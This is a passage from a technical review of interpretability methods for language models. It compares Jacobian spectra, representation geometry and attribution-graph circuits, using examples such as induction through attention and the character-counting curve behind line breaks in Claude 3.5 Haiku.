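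A replacement can reconstruct each block's output accurately and still change the model's final predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders reconstructed feed-forward outputs about as well as some methods that keep only a few of the original neurons, but changed the models' final predictions substantially more.

Cross-layer features can also hide amplification. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer revealed a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1, which is easier to read but leaves out the layer-by-layer growth that a Jacobian measures.

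Freezing attention removes the most important part of an induction circuit from the attribution graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that information from the first "Sally" produced the answer, but not why the second "Aunt" attended to it.

### What a full Jacobian includes

A full Jacobian does respond to the mark $m_A$, because it includes changes in the attention weights. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives this response exactly. When the query changes, the response depends on the attention-weighted covariance of the token states, so it nearly vanishes when one token receives almost all the attention.

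A Jacobian can therefore give a very wrong estimate of the effect of removing the mark. The table continues the numerical example, assuming that, without the mark, B scores the same as every other token, and that only B's value vector affects B's output score.

| Lead of B's attention score | Change predicted with frozen attention | Change predicted by the full Jacobian | Actual change in B's output score |
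|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −7.5 | −3.7 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.02 | −5.0 |

With a lead of 15, B already has 99.97 percent of the attention. Slightly weakening the mark makes almost no difference, but removing it stops the copying completely. So a small entry in a Jacobian is poor evidence that a direction is unimportant.

The Jacobian also doesn't show that $m_A$ means "preceded by A". The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method from Anthropic, partly identifies what directions mean. It multiplies a hidden state by an averaged Jacobian and converts the result into scores for words. Ostrow and colleagues show that the direction the lens assigns to a word is a mixture of the Jacobian's singular directions. A singular direction has more weight in the mixture if the Jacobian amplifies it strongly and its effect at the output resembles the word.

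Because averaging favours consistent effects, the lens would underweight a feature whose effect reverses in some contexts. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of an instruction such as "today is opposite day".

### Tracing why a token attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend attribution graphs to attention scores. If the state at the query token is a sum of features $x_i f_i$ and the state at the key token is a sum of features $y_j g_j$, the score is proportional to

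$$\sum_{i,j} x_i\,y_j\,(f_iW_Q)\cdot(g_jW_K)$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. Biases and reconstruction errors add further terms.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" because a feature for first names matches a feature for titles. As a result, the "Sally" token gains a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads match this feature and copy "Sally". The circuit resembles the simple induction head, but the feature it adds to "Sally" is more general than "preceded by this exact token".

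Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of a selected 3 to 10 percent of heads. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads, probably because unedited heads otherwise compensate for the loss.

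The method explains attention scores better than it explains final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of every competing token. Another drawback is that attribution through the feed-forward blocks relies on a local linear approximation, as a Jacobian does. This is because Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer, instead of transcoders, to identify which heads carry each edge.

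Other methods aim to describe attention more simply. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional features that components write to tokens and that cause later heads to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into a few interpretable parts and measures how much those parts leave unexplained.

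*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. After this training, 90 percent of the attribution in ten graphs came from 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than before. The resulting circuits are easier to study, but they may differ from those of the original GPT-2.

### A curve that counts characters

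Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, combined features, geometry and attention heads to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. They tested the model on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line, even though it receives tokens rather than characters.

In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The continuation " aluminum." would add 10, so the model should start a new line.

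Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, and six dimensions contained 95 percent of their variance. Ten features, each active over a range of counts, approximately trace the same curve.

A simplified version with a circle shows why a curve is useful. Place each count $i$ at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and each line width $k$ at $2k$ degrees. If a head rotates the counts by 16 degrees, the inner product between count and width is

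$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(k-i-8)\big)$$

The product is largest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the line width. If counts and widths lay along a single straight line, the product would grow with both numbers instead of peaking at a difference of eight.

Haiku's "boundary heads" work in a similar way. In the residual stream, the directions for count and line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after a boundary head applies its query and key matrices to these directions, each count has a similarity close to 1 with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break as the current line nears its end. One head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets could.

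Later in the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary in this space separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 percent of the time.

Three interventions support this account:

- Erasing the main directions of the counting curve in one early layer greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break.
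- Replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough.
- Inserting "@@" without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

The third test is the most impressive because it came from studying the heads on other text. In listings of code changes, where "@@" is a delimiter, heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested reduced the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that disrupted it strongly came mostly from code, and strings that disrupted it more also tended to shift attention more.

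The features were also necessary for finding the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Once they had used features to identify the relevant variables, the curve gave a much simpler description than dozens of interacting features. The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines.

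### Does the counting curve appear in other models?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for similar curves in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. In most models, three dimensions accounted for 94 to 98 percent of the variance between counts. A linear probe predicted the count best at a layer between 3 and 18, depending on the model, whereas Haiku's count was already clear after layer 1.

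A probe could read the count from a model that still predicted line breaks poorly. In Pythia-160M, the probe explained 74 percent of the variance in the count, but the model predicted only 36 percent of the line breaks. Pythia-410M predicted 64 percent of them, although the probe explained about the same share of the variance, 72 percent. The larger model must be better at something else, perhaps at comparing the count with the line width.

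T-Tech also reports that the curve in Llama 3.1 8B turns steadily by about 1.9 degrees per character. This is weak evidence of a counting mechanism, because the first two principal components of a 150-step random walk would also turn steadily, by about 1.6 degrees per step. T-Tech did not intervene on the curves, so its replication is stronger evidence for their geometry than for the counting mechanism.

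### Comparing the accounts on the same tests

| Test | Spectra | Shapes | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts an intervention's effect | well for small changes | well for the counting curve; untested for most measures of paths | often the direction, less often the size |
| Holds for finite changes | only while the response stays nearly linear | yes, for the counts tested | in tested cases; frozen graphs fail if attention changes |
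| Transfers across prompts and models | similar patterns, different numbers | similar counting curves in different layers | induction does; most graphs describe one prompt |
| Names a cause | a layer or type of block | not by itself | specific heads and features |

Spectral analysis has the broadest coverage. Fernando and Guitchounts applied the same measures to every layer of three models without labeling anything. Removing non-normality weakened the bottleneck in all three, though only in a chain of matrices. Nettasinghe and Joseph showed that a linear account can also predict the effects of finite interventions in a running model. Their ranking of steering effects in GPT-2 large was almost perfect. Jaca and colleagues traced amplification to types of block, but not to features.

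The counting curve is the best case for geometry because experimenters can use it to set the count to a chosen value, and the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Classifiers on depth paths can predict whether an answer is correct, but they don't show which change to the path would fix a wrong one.

Circuit explanations are strongest when they predict a specific and unexpected failure, as with "@@". Their broader predictions are less precise. Ameisen and colleagues used their graphs to calculate how much one feature influences another, and across pairs of features this had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. In case studies, they typically tried interventions at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes a proposed circuit easier to confirm.

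A circuit found on selected prompts can also leave out much of what the model does. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, but the smaller circuits that researchers interpreted accounted for about a fifth of it (a faithfulness of 0.21).

Different prompts can use different features for the same output. Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on every prompt in a set of twelve that Haiku completed with "during". Their graphs normally show only active features, so they also omit features that matter because they were suppressed. For example, familiar names switch off Haiku's features for being unable to answer. On an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the prompt's tokens were error nodes, and the researchers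 could not trace why Haiku refused.

Circuit methods can start from a direction found by geometric analysis. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds attribution graphs that explain a probe's score rather than a next-token score. Applied to the factuality probe in Gemma 3, such a graph might show which features reverse the probe's scores after a long conversation. If the reversal depends on where the question's tokens attend, the graph would also need to account for attention.

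One could use the counting curve to test directly whether a circuit can explain a spectrum. The test would compute full Jacobians from an early layer to the output at many points along a line of text, in an open model that breaks lines well, such as Gemma 2 9B. If the mechanism resembles Haiku's, a small change in the count should affect the output strongly when the next word barely fits and very little elsewhere. Averaging over ordinary text would mostly hide this effect, which may be one reason we can learn so little about what a model computes from a list of its most amplified directions.
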